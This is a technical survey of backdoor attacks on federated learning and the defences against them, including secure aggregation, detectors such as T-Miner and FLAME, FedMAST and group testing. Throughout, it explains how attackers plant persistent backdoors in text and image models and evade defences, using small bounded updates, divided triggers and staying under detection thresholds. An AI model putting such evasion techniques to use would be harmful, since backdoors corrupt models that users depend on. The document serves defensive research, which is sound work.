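Gascón and Raykova (2026) report in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that its use has remained limited because phones had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Their new protocol needs only one message from each phone. It adds up encrypted contributions and their keys in parallel, much like the toy example with the keys 300, 500 and 250. A small committee of clients holds the hints that unlock the total. The committee's help reveals only the sum, with noise added for differential privacy.

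Google is introducing this system for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features on the phone. The system collects statistics on how well the classifiers perform but does not train them, so it is not yet an example of masked model updates. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) lists secure aggregation among the protections used in training the models behind Gboard, Google's keyboard.

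The main alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google uses such hardware to find new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages. If the hardware decrypts each client's contribution internally, it could also run a backdoor detector there and release only the verdict. But researchers regularly find ways to extract data from these environments, as Gascón and Raykova acknowledge. Their 2026 design therefore keeps individual contributions encrypted even inside the protected hardware, so a detector there would have access only to the sum.

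## Scanning the global model after aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but not the model that the updates produce. The server needs only the old model and the weighted sum of the updates to compute the new global model. Unless the system also encrypts the sum, the server ends every round with white-box access to a complete classifier and can run any of the four detectors on it.

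If a backdoor works in the global model, the server can look for it there, even under secure aggregation. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overstated the problem when they wrote that with secure aggregation "there is no way to detect that aggregation includes a malicious model", or to find out who submitted it. They are right that the server can't identify the submitter, at least within a single round. They also ruled out detectors that inspect the finished model, arguing that the model leaks training data. But a server that runs federated averaging already holds the model, so scanning it gives the server no new access.

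*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a study of question-answering systems, considers a dishonest server that plants a backdoor itself. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the server still obtains the aggregate and can modify the final model. An honest server can use the same access to scan that model for backdoors.

Scanning the global model also takes much less time than scanning every client's model. With 100 clients per round, T-Miner would need 14.1 minutes instead of 23.5 hours. The global model reflects many clients' data, so one restaurant's odd reviews are less likely to cause a false alarm.

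### Equal sums, different culprits

After aggregation, the server can no longer tell who planted the backdoor. Suppose a model has two weights, one that classifies ordinary reviews and one that makes the model react to a trigger. Three clients with equal shares send updates, and one is an attacker.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 3 attacks | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 9) | (6, 9) |
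| Client 1 attacks | (2, 9) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 9) |

In both cases the global model moves by (2, 3), a third of the sum, and acquires the same backdoor. Any deterministic rule for identifying the attacker from the sum receives (6, 9) both times, so it gives the same answer and is wrong at least once. A randomized rule does no better, because it picks client 3 with the same probability in both cases. If all three clients are equally likely to be the attacker, either kind of rule is right a third of the time on average, the same as guessing.

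A better detector cannot overcome this limit, because everything it computes from the new global model, whether gradients, attention weights or a recovered trigger, depends only on the old model and the sum of the client updates.

The argument assumes that the server sees only a single sum. *SAFELearning* (2021) assigns clients to random subgroups in each round and reveals enough of each subgroup's combined model for the server to compare them. If 100 clients form ten equal groups, an alarm about one group reduces the suspects from 100 to ten. The equal-sums argument still applies within that group. Honest clients lose some privacy, because each now hides among ten clients instead of 100.

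A server that knows who took part in each round could also compare rounds to look for the attacker. Suppose it draws ten of 100 clients each time, and a backdoor becomes abruptly stronger in three separate rounds. An honest client has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of having been in all three, so on average only about 0.1 of the 99 honest clients would have been in all three with the attacker. This works only if the attacker takes part repeatedly and the detector picks out the right rounds. If the attacker acts once, the server is left with ten suspects. The server could also use this comparison to work out who types a private word, so clients who care about privacy would be unlikely to welcome it.

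### One client among a hundred

With $n$ equally weighted clients, each update counts for $1/n$. If there are 100 clients and an attacker's model gains 5 units on the trigger weight, the global model gains 0.05. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that merely training on poisoned examples works poorly because averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution, and the rest soon disappears from the global model.

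An attacker can offset the dilution by enlarging the update, and masking hides the update's size from the server. The server can still measure how far the global model moved. Late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out, an unusually large step might be a sign of an attack. But attackers can keep the step small by looking for a backdoored model close to the current one.

In the 2018 experiments, one client attacking in a single round planted a backdoor that worked immediately, though its accuracy then gradually declined. This happened both in classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 clients and ten participating per round, and in predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with 83,293 clients and 100 per round. Data poisoning without enlarging the update failed to plant a backdoor in one round.

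In the image models, the backdoor's accuracy dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, even though the attacker had left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that honest clients' training first moved the model away from the attacker's solution, but further training tended to bring the backdoor back. A clean scan a few rounds after an attack would therefore not rule out the backdoor's return, even if the detector made no mistake.

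More recent work shows that several attackers can plant a backdoor without enlarging their updates if they send enough of them. In the main experiments of Lian and colleagues, four of 100 clients sent a total of about 80 malicious updates, all of normal size. When all four used the complete trigger, it reached a success rate of at least 80% in 57 of 60 models. Adding attackers raised success in every setting, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The number of malicious updates seems to matter more than the number of attackers. In a separate test with enlarged updates, one attacker who sent four came within 6.1 percentage points of the success rate of four attackers who sent one each.

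Fenaux and colleagues broke 13 federated defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with one. Their attacker knew every honest client's update in advance, a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

### Backdoors that outlast the attack

*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack stops in which its success rate stays above 50%. By that measure, some recent backdoors last about as long as the experiments that track them. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked an undefended system during a 100-round window. The success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds, almost until the experiment ended. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the attackers left after round 400 and only honest clients continued. The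 backdoor remained stable for over 1,000 rounds, while two older attacks gradually faded.

Other attacks fall in between. Lian and colleagues cite one with 14 malicious clients. After 120 honest rounds, its success rate was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. They also found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed did not measure whether the backdoor lasts once the attackers stop. A high success rate while poisoning continues is weak evidence of persistence. *STAIN-FL* (2026) likewise found that peak effectiveness was a poor predictor of the long-term threat, and that honest aggregation alone did not remove the backdoor.

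Most of these results come from simulations with small images, and researchers who introduce an attack have a reason to choose conditions in which it lasts. Backdoors could well last longer in text models, however. In the Reddit word predictor, 94% of the weights were word embeddings, and each client updated only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger is rare, honest clients seldom change the weights that encode it. Even a backdoor with a common phrase as its trigger stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

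Backdoors planted near convergence tended to stay, while those planted in the first rounds tended to disappear quickly because the model was still learning common patterns and the updates were large.

### Detectors and half-formed backdoors

The four detectors' original tests used backdoors that were already strong. A federated backdoor may strengthen or weaken over many rounds, and a scan can take place at any point during them.

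T-Miner can detect backdoors that succeed less often than its 60% threshold, and it caught all but 16 of 150 such models. Azizi and colleagues explain that the generator had combined trigger words with other words into phrases that succeeded often enough to pass the threshold. But all 16 misses were among the 30 hate-speech classifiers, so T-Miner missed more than half of the models for that task. If a missed backdoor is still growing stronger, a later scan may catch it. An attacker who knows the threshold could try to hold the backdoor just below it.

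MNTD learns from shadow models trained centrally on data that was 5% to 50% poisoned. Xu and colleagues tested it on models poisoned at the same rates, whose backdoors succeeded 90% to nearly 100% of the time. In federated training, the poisoned share can be far smaller. Lian and colleagues' four attackers put the trigger on 5 to 20 of every 64 examples, which is about 0.3% to 1.25% of the examples behind the global model if all 100 clients count equally. The comparison is rough, because attackers can train for longer than honest clients and a small share can still produce a strong backdoor. MNTD responds to the model's outputs rather than the poisoning rate, but its training examples include no backdoor that works a third of the time.

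The server could create such examples by simulating the whole federated process, with and without attackers, and saving models from many rounds. That would give MNTD shadow models at every stage of training, which should reduce its sensitivity to training length. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' photograph task, one pass through a client's data took 0.2 seconds. With ten clients and two passes each, a round takes 4 seconds, so 256 simulated runs of 500 rounds would take about six days. The server would still have only its own small dataset to divide among the simulated clients. Xu and colleagues did not test anything like this.

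If the server has no clean sentences for PICCOLO, the clients could run the search, since they have labelled text and receive the global model. The federated defence BaFFLe also relies on clients to check each new model. A partly learned backdoor would probably not reach the 90% success rate that PICCOLO's direct test requires. Detection would then depend on the discriminativity analysis, whose threshold Liu and colleagues set without using any federated models.

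The number of possible targets is a separate problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor had a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and one of their backdoors made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Even at one minute per word, PICCOLO would need about 35 days to check every word as a possible target in a single global model.

AttenTD also requires its inserted words to flip 90% of the sentences, so it could easily miss a half-formed backdoor. Some federated systems reduce communication by freezing BERT and training only the small classifier on top. A backdoor planted that way doesn't change BERT's attention, so AttenTD's final check can't detect it.

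### Five hundred scans

A customer scans a downloaded model once. A server that scans after every round repeats the test hundreds of times, and even a low false-positive rate adds up. At T-Miner's rate of 3 in 240, the expected number of false alarms in 500 rounds without an attack is

$$500 \times \frac{3}{240} = 6.25.$$

If errors in different rounds were independent, the server would have a 50% chance of at least one false alarm after 55 rounds and a 99.8% chance after 500. At the rate for restaurant reviews, where 3 of 40 clean models caused an alarm, it could expect 37 or 38 false alarms over 500 rounds. Those 500 scans would take just under five days.

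To keep the chance of any false alarm in 500 independent scans below 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 10,000. Azizi and colleagues' main test included 240 clean models, far too few to establish such a low rate.

Consecutive global models are nearly identical, so the errors would not be independent. The average could remain 6.25, but some training runs would have no false alarms and others would have many in a row. Once the global model relies too heavily on a word like "delicious", T-Miner may flag the model in every round. Restoring an earlier version would not help for long, because the clients' reviews contain this pattern and the model would learn it again.

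Repeated scanning also gives a weak detector more chances to catch a backdoor that persists. In Liu and colleagues' largest test, T-Miner caught 13% of backdoored transformers and wrongly flagged 4% of clean ones. If errors were independent between scans, 20 scans would catch 93% of the backdoors but also raise a false alarm in 55% of clean runs. The 93% estimate is almost certainly too optimistic. If T-Miner misses a backdoor because its generator cannot produce the trigger, it will probably miss it again in the next round.

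Because many backdoors last for hundreds of rounds, the server could scan every 50th global model instead. Over 500 rounds, this would take ten scans and 2.35 hours of computing, with an expected 0.125 false alarms. This is reasonable if users receive only scanned versions. If the system sends every new global model straight to users' phones, a backdoor could be in use for 49 rounds before the next scan.

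### Rejecting, restoring or repairing

After an alarm, the server can reject the latest round and keep the previous global model. This works best against a sudden attack. If the backdoor grew from many ordinary-sized updates, the previous model contains most of it too.

Rejecting a global model also discards the honest clients' updates. If four of 100 clients are attackers and the server draws ten clients per round, about 35% of rounds include at least one attacker. Even a perfect detector that rejected all of those rounds would waste more than a third of the training.

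To recover from a slow attack, the server has to restore a model from before the backdoor formed. With 500 stored models, it can scan the middle one, continue with the earlier or later half depending on the result, and find where the backdoor began in about nine scans, which would take T-Miner roughly two hours. This search assumes that a backdoor stays detectable once present, which was not true of the photograph models whose backdoor faded and returned.

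In either case, the server cannot exclude the attacker, who remains a client and can try again. If one of 100 clients is an attacker and the server draws ten per round, the attacker is selected every ten rounds on average. In a system the size of the Reddit experiment, an attacker with eight clients would have one selected about once in 100 rounds, which leaves more time to finish training before the next attempt.

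The server can also try to remove the backdoor from the current model. Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned global models on 2,000 clean examples, limiting gradient size because the original method often destroyed the weights. This removed a simple backdoor planted by one of 20 clients. They expect fine-tuning to fail on backdoors that changed the model more.

Lian and colleagues' repair experiment may be the published test closest to scanning federated global models. They gave the server 100 clean images to repair CIFAR-10 models with known backdoors, using five training runs per setting. Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning left the backdoors in place. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and trains the model to ignore it, reduced attack success to between 12% and 58%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points.

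The results depended on how the attackers had arranged the trigger. With its four pieces in the corners of the image, the attack succeeded 35.4% of the time after the repair if every attacker had trained on the complete trigger, and 58.4% of the time if each had trained on only one piece. Before the repair, the two success rates were only 7.1 points apart.

So trigger reconstruction can find something useful in a federated model. But every model in this experiment had a backdoor, and the experiment used Neural Cleanse to repair them, not to decide whether they were clean. It therefore gives no false-positive rate, which a server would need most before scanning hundreds of models. Its triggers were also image patches, whereas T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD all search for words.

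## Defences designed for what a federated server can see

MNTD, T-Miner, PICCOLO and AttenTD all need a readable model, and all except T-Miner need clean data. In federated learning, the server may lack either, and masking stops it from attributing updates to clients. Defences built for this setting use a substitute for whatever is missing, and each substitute depends on a new assumption.

### Comparing the clients with one another

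A server that can read the updates but has no data can compare the clients in a round with one another. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that an attacker who trains mostly on triggered examples produces an update that stands out, while one who trains on only a few produces a weak backdoor, which averaging dilutes. The attacker could enlarge the weak update, but the server can shrink any update above a certain length (clipping).

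DeepSight looks for clients whose training data was concentrated on a few labels. A classifier's last layer has one neuron per class, and an example changes the neuron of its own class the most. For each class $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes in that neuron's weights and bias to get an energy $E_i$, then computes its share:

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}.$$

In a ten-class task, DeepSight counts the classes whose share of the total squared energy is more than a tenth of the largest share. If an honest client has energies between 3 and 5, their squares lie between 9 and 25, the cut-off is at most 2.5, and all ten classes count. An attacker's update might have an energy of 10 for the target class and 2 for each of the others. The squares are then 100 and 4, the cut-off is 10, and only the target class counts. DeepSight labels a client suspicious if its count is no more than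 half the round's median count. Enlarging the update doesn't help the attacker, because it multiplies every energy by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged.

An honest client with unusual data may also have a low count. DeepSight therefore groups clients that seem to have trained on similar data, and rejects a group only if enough of its members are suspicious. For one of its similarity measures, the server runs 20,000 random inputs through each client's model and the global model, and averages the ratio of their probabilities for each class. The inputs can be meaningless because the measure uses only the change from the global model.

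The label count cannot work on an ordinary two-class sentiment classifier. With two softmax outputs, each training example changes the two output neurons by equal amounts in opposite directions. Both energies are therefore equal, so every client has a count of two and DeepSight flags no client as suspicious. This follows from the formulas and is not a published test result. Rieger and colleagues' running example is a word predictor with 50,000 possible outputs, which gives the method many more outputs to compare.

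Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, use the direction and length of the updates instead. In each round, the server does three things:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of updates and looks for one cluster with more than half of the clients. It discards all updates outside the cluster.
2. It finds the median length of all the updates and shrinks any longer ones to that length.
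3. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise to the new global model, in proportion to the median length.

The first step depends on an honest majority. With 100 clients, the cluster needs at least 51 members, and if 51 attackers sent similar updates, FLAME would keep theirs. The noise is meant to remove any backdoor that survives the first two steps. Nguyen and colleagues' proof of how much noise is enough covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks is experimental.

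A malicious minority can also defeat FLAME. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, where the attackers knew every honest update in advance, two malicious clients out of 20 reached an attack success rate of 56%, and eight reached 98%. FLAME's filter and clipping both target large deviations, so it is vulnerable to many attackers who each deviate a little.

### FedMAST and the cost to honest clients

In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) argue that an attacker who hides one sign of poisoning tends to leave another. Their defence, FedMAST, computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how the change is spread over the layers. It then makes three comparisons. The first two are with other clients' features, taken in small families and then in selected pairs, and the third is with the features of previously accepted updates. FedMAST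 normally rejects an update if two of the three comparisons raise an alarm.

A separate test checks whether a client's small changes keep going in the same direction each time it takes part. It keeps a running average of the client's scores, with the newest score counting for 30%. A client that scores 1 every time has an average of 1, while one whose scores alternate between 1 and −1 settles at an average of about 0.18 in size. An alarm requires an average above 0.5, so only the first client could trigger one. Removing this test raised the success rate of one attack from 1% to 24%.

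Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table compares FedMAST with FLAME against three attacks. In LGA, attackers imitate the direction of honest updates layer by layer. In DBA, they divide the trigger among themselves, and in 3DFed they take different roles, including decoys. Attack success is the average over the last 100 of 200 rounds.

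| Attack | Attackers per round | FLAME: attack success | FLAME: honest updates rejected | FedMAST: attack success | FedMAST: honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGA | 3 of 10 | 94.7% | 26.2% | 1.6% | 23.8% |
| DBA | 4 of 10 | 89.5% | 18.1% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed | 3 of 10 | 85.3% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

FedMAST was also tested against an attack built to evade its features. The attack's success rate was 1% against FedMAST and 26% against FLAME. But the attacker did not target the running average, so a better-informed one might do more damage.

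Lian and colleagues criticise evaluations of divided triggers that test only the assembled trigger. In their experiments, the best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate on models trained on the pieces. Subramanian and colleagues' DBA test also used only the assembled trigger. This probably matters little for FedMAST, which accepted none of the malicious updates in that test, but the FLAME figure may not cover everything an attacker could do with the model.

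FedMAST's main drawback is that it rejects honest updates, up to 29% of them when data was more uneven. It also rejects the same honest clients repeatedly. In the six main experiments, it rejected updates from five clients' data partitions 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. Under LGA, the most frequently rejected clients had labels about as mixed as everyone else's, so a server could not easily predict which clients it would exclude. The threshold for the running average may contribute. It is the 85th percentile of the clients seen often enough, or 0.5 if that is higher, so up to about 15% of those clients can exceed it even if all are honest.

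The main experiments also gave FedMAST a record of 50 earlier rounds without attacks, which a real server may not have. When Subramanian and colleagues started without this record and with an attacker already active, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time in the first two rounds. FedMAST then rejected all 98 later malicious updates, though this test covered only one type of attack. FedMAST also needs lasting client identifiers, and an attacker who could return under a new identifier would not be linked to their history. Subramanian and colleagues leave that case to future work.

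FedMAST adds about 2.7 seconds to a round, whereas T-Miner would take 2.35 hours to scan ten clients' models. FedMAST flags clients that look suspicious but doesn't produce a candidate trigger. Like DeepSight and the basic version of FLAME, it can't run on masked updates.

### Dividing each update between two servers

The FLAME paper also describes a version that keeps the updates private using secure two-party computation, which lets two servers compute a result together without either seeing the inputs. Suppose a client's update is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. The client could send 730 to one server and 275 to the other. Each number is random on its own, but they add up to 1,005, which equals 5 modulo 1,000.

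To add two clients' updates, each server adds the shares it holds. Multiplications and comparisons require the servers to exchange further messages, and FLAME needs many of both to compute angles, form clusters and find a median. Yalame, who co-authored FLAME, describes these protocols as protecting the clients' training data and preventing inference attacks on their models.

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot identify which client attacked. When filtering runs on secret shares instead, each client's shares stay separate until the filtering is finished, so the computation can exclude one client without revealing its update.

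The new assumption is that the two servers do not collude, since they could read every update by pooling their shares. Nguyen and colleagues also consider operators who are curious but follow the protocol; clients would need stronger protection against operators who cheat. The private version makes the same decisions as the ordinary one, so it would presumably fail against the same attackers.

In principle, two servers could run MNTD, T-Miner, PICCOLO or AttenTD this way, since two-party computation can evaluate any function. MNTD is the most plausible because it needs only ten queries per model and a small meta-classifier. T-Miner takes 14 minutes per model with ordinary computing and would take far longer with two-party computation.

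### Clean data from the clients

A server with its own clean data can compare each client's model with a trusted one, but Tusar and Sazid found that this often isn't enough. On one network-intrusion dataset with a strong trigger, attack success was between 93% and 97%, with or without a defence. When they varied only the strength of the trigger, their defence RepGuard reduced attack success from 40% to 10% for the weakest trigger, but at four times that strength, attack success was close to 100% with every method. Defences did better on another dataset, lowering attack success from almost 100% to between 40% and 59%.

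When RepGuard was given the attacker's exact trigger, attack success in a moderate setting fell from 49% to 12%. Clean data is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the trigger, at least in these intrusion detectors.

BaFFLe uses the clients' data, which is much more plentiful. After each round, the server sends the new global model and several earlier ones to a random set of clients. Each client measures how often each model misclassifies each class in its own data. If the latest change in these errors looks unusual compared with earlier changes, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients do so, the server discards the round.

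BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because nobody has to read an individual update, but it requires enough honest voters. Suppose $m$ of $n$ voters are malicious and rejection takes $q$ votes. The attackers cannot force a rejection alone if $m < q$, and they cannot block one if $q \le n - m$ and every honest voter notices the backdoor. With three attackers among ten voters, the server could set $q$ anywhere from four to seven to meet both conditions.

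The proviso about honest voters is the weak point, because a voter tests the model on ordinary data, where a well-made backdoor hardly shows. BaFFLe relies on the attack having a side effect on at least one class, or on some clients having examples that naturally contain the trigger. The BaFFLe paper reports detecting all the attacks it tested, with a false-positive rate below 5%. At 5%, a server would discard 25 of every 500 good rounds. The votes also can't identify the attacker, because clients test only the combined model.

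*CrowdGuard* (2022) traces poisoned models to the clients that sent them by having clients inspect one another's individual models. Each client runs the models on its own data and compares how their hidden-layer neurons behave. The server combines the clients' reports and removes suspicious models in several passes, so that one poisoned model doesn't hide another. The inspection takes place in a trusted execution environment to stop clients from extracting private data from the models.

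*CrowdGuard* reports perfect separation of poisoned and honest models in a range of scenarios, but its privacy depends on that hardware resisting attack. The inspections can also require large downloads. BERT has about 110 million weights, or 440 megabytes at four bytes each, so a client that inspected 99 other BERT models would have to download almost 44 gigabytes per round. Two hospitals could manage this kind of exchange, but it would be too much for a phone.

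Decentralised learning has no server, so only other participants can inspect a model. Each participant, or node, sends its model to its neighbours, who can read it and have labelled data to test it with. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses this access for trigger inversion on images. In its system, ARGUS, each node searches a neighbour's model for a small patch that causes the model to assign pictures to one class.

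Honest nodes with unusual data cause many false alarms in this search. ARGUS therefore compares the patches that different nodes find in the same model, which tend to be similar if the trigger is real and unrelated if the alarms are false. A node rejects the model only if at least $\kappa$ of the sender's other neighbours have found a similar patch, so every node needs at least $\kappa + 1$ honest neighbours. Biswas and colleagues report that attack success fell from over 70% to below 7%, with accuracy within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities.

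The same comparison might work less well for text. If an honest restaurant's model has learned to associate "terrace" with good reviews, several neighbours could independently find that word, and their agreement would make the false alarm look like a real trigger. ARGUS also requires every node to share its complete model with its neighbours, so it offers none of the privacy of secure aggregation.

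### Proofs about hidden updates

Cryptographic proofs let the server check a masked update without reading it. RoFL has each client send a commitment to its update, which hides the update from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the update's length is below a limit and reveals nothing else about it. The sum of the commitments is itself a commitment to the sum of the updates, so the server can also check that the total it receives comes from the updates the clients gave proofs for.

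EIFFeL supports more general checks, such as whether an update is similar enough to a reference. Clients send one another shares of their updates and verify the proofs together. This requires more than two thirds of the clients to be honest, whereas FLAME needs only a simple majority.

A length limit stops an attacker from multiplying an update by 100, but a small update can still carry a backdoor. Length measures the total change and ignores where it occurs. An honest update that changes a million weights by 0.001 each has a length of

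$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001^2} = 1.$$

An update that changes only 100 weights by 0.1 each has the same length, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. An attacker can use the full permitted length to change the few weights that make the model respond to the trigger.

Small changes of this kind can also accumulate. If 100 clients count equally in the average, the attacker's update moves each of those 100 weights by 0.001 in the global model. After 80 such updates, each weight has moved by 0.08, unless honest training reverses the change, which is unlikely if the trigger is rare.

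Fenaux and colleagues found that limiting the length of updates helped little in their worst case. One malicious client out of 20, sending updates exactly at the limit, reached a 90% attack success rate, while the model's normal accuracy was 88%. A much stricter limit would stop the attack but also greatly reduce accuracy.

They propose that the server filter the updates to defend against large deviations, then fine-tune the global model on clean data to remove small ones. Three combinations of filtering and fine-tuning withstood every attack they tried, but all three use filters that need readable updates. A server could combine a proven length limit with fine-tuning and keep the updates masked, but that pairing is not among the three.

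A client could conceivably prove that its model passes a backdoor detector. But the client has to know the test to prove that it passed, and attackers who knew MNTD's meta-classifier always evaded it. The server might prevent this by choosing a random meta-classifier after the clients had committed to their updates, as MNTD-robust does when it inspects a supplier's model. Proving the result for a large network would still take a lot of computation.

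### Overlapping groups

FedGT restores some of the server's ability to trace an attack to particular clients. It borrows an idea from medical screening, where a laboratory pools several samples and tests the mixture. The server receives masked sums for several overlapping groups of clients instead of one sum for everybody. It adds each group's average update to the global model, tests the resulting models, and infers which set of malicious clients would best explain the results.

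Suppose nine clients form a grid, and each row and each column is a group.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | client 1 | client 2 | client 3 |
| **Row 2** | client 4 | client 5 | client 6 |
| **Row 3** | client 7 | client 8 | client 9 |

If the models for row 2 and column B have a backdoor and the other four don't, the attacker is client 5, the only client in both groups. The server has tested six models instead of nine and has not read any individual update.

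Two attackers can make the result ambiguous. If clients 1 and 5 both attack, the server finds backdoors in rows 1 and 2 and columns A and B. Clients 2 and 4 would produce the same pattern. FedGT chooses the most likely explanation using the expected share of attackers, but here both pairs are equally likely. The server therefore needs more groups or has to exclude two honest clients.

As with SAFELearning's subgroups, the clients give up some privacy, because the grid hides each of them among three instead of nine. Overlapping groups can reveal even more if the server chooses them carelessly. For example, it could subtract the sum for clients 1, 2 and 3 from the sum for clients 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get client 4's update. The grid prevents this because adding and subtracting its six sums always gives either zero or a result that involves at least three clients.

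A ten-by-ten grid divides 100 clients into 20 overlapping groups of ten, one for each row and column. T-Miner could scan the 20 group models in 4.7 hours, compared with 23.5 hours for all 100 client models. Grouping also reduces false accusations, because an honest client is accused only if both its row and its column are flagged. At T-Miner's false-positive rate of 1.25%, a round without an attacker would have a 1.4% chance of at least one false accusation, compared with 72% if each client's model were scanned separately. These probabilities assume independent errors, which may not hold because all the groups start from the same global model.

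The server can also make a backdoor easier to find by using smaller groups, since an attacker's update makes up a tenth of the average for a group of ten but only a hundredth of the full average. However, smaller groups reduce privacy further.

FedGT tests the group models on a small validation set held by the server. This can expose an attack that lowers accuracy, such as one that swaps the labels of two classes. It won't expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the validation set, however the server arranges the groups. To catch such a backdoor, the server would need a detector that can find an unknown trigger in a partly diluted backdoor.
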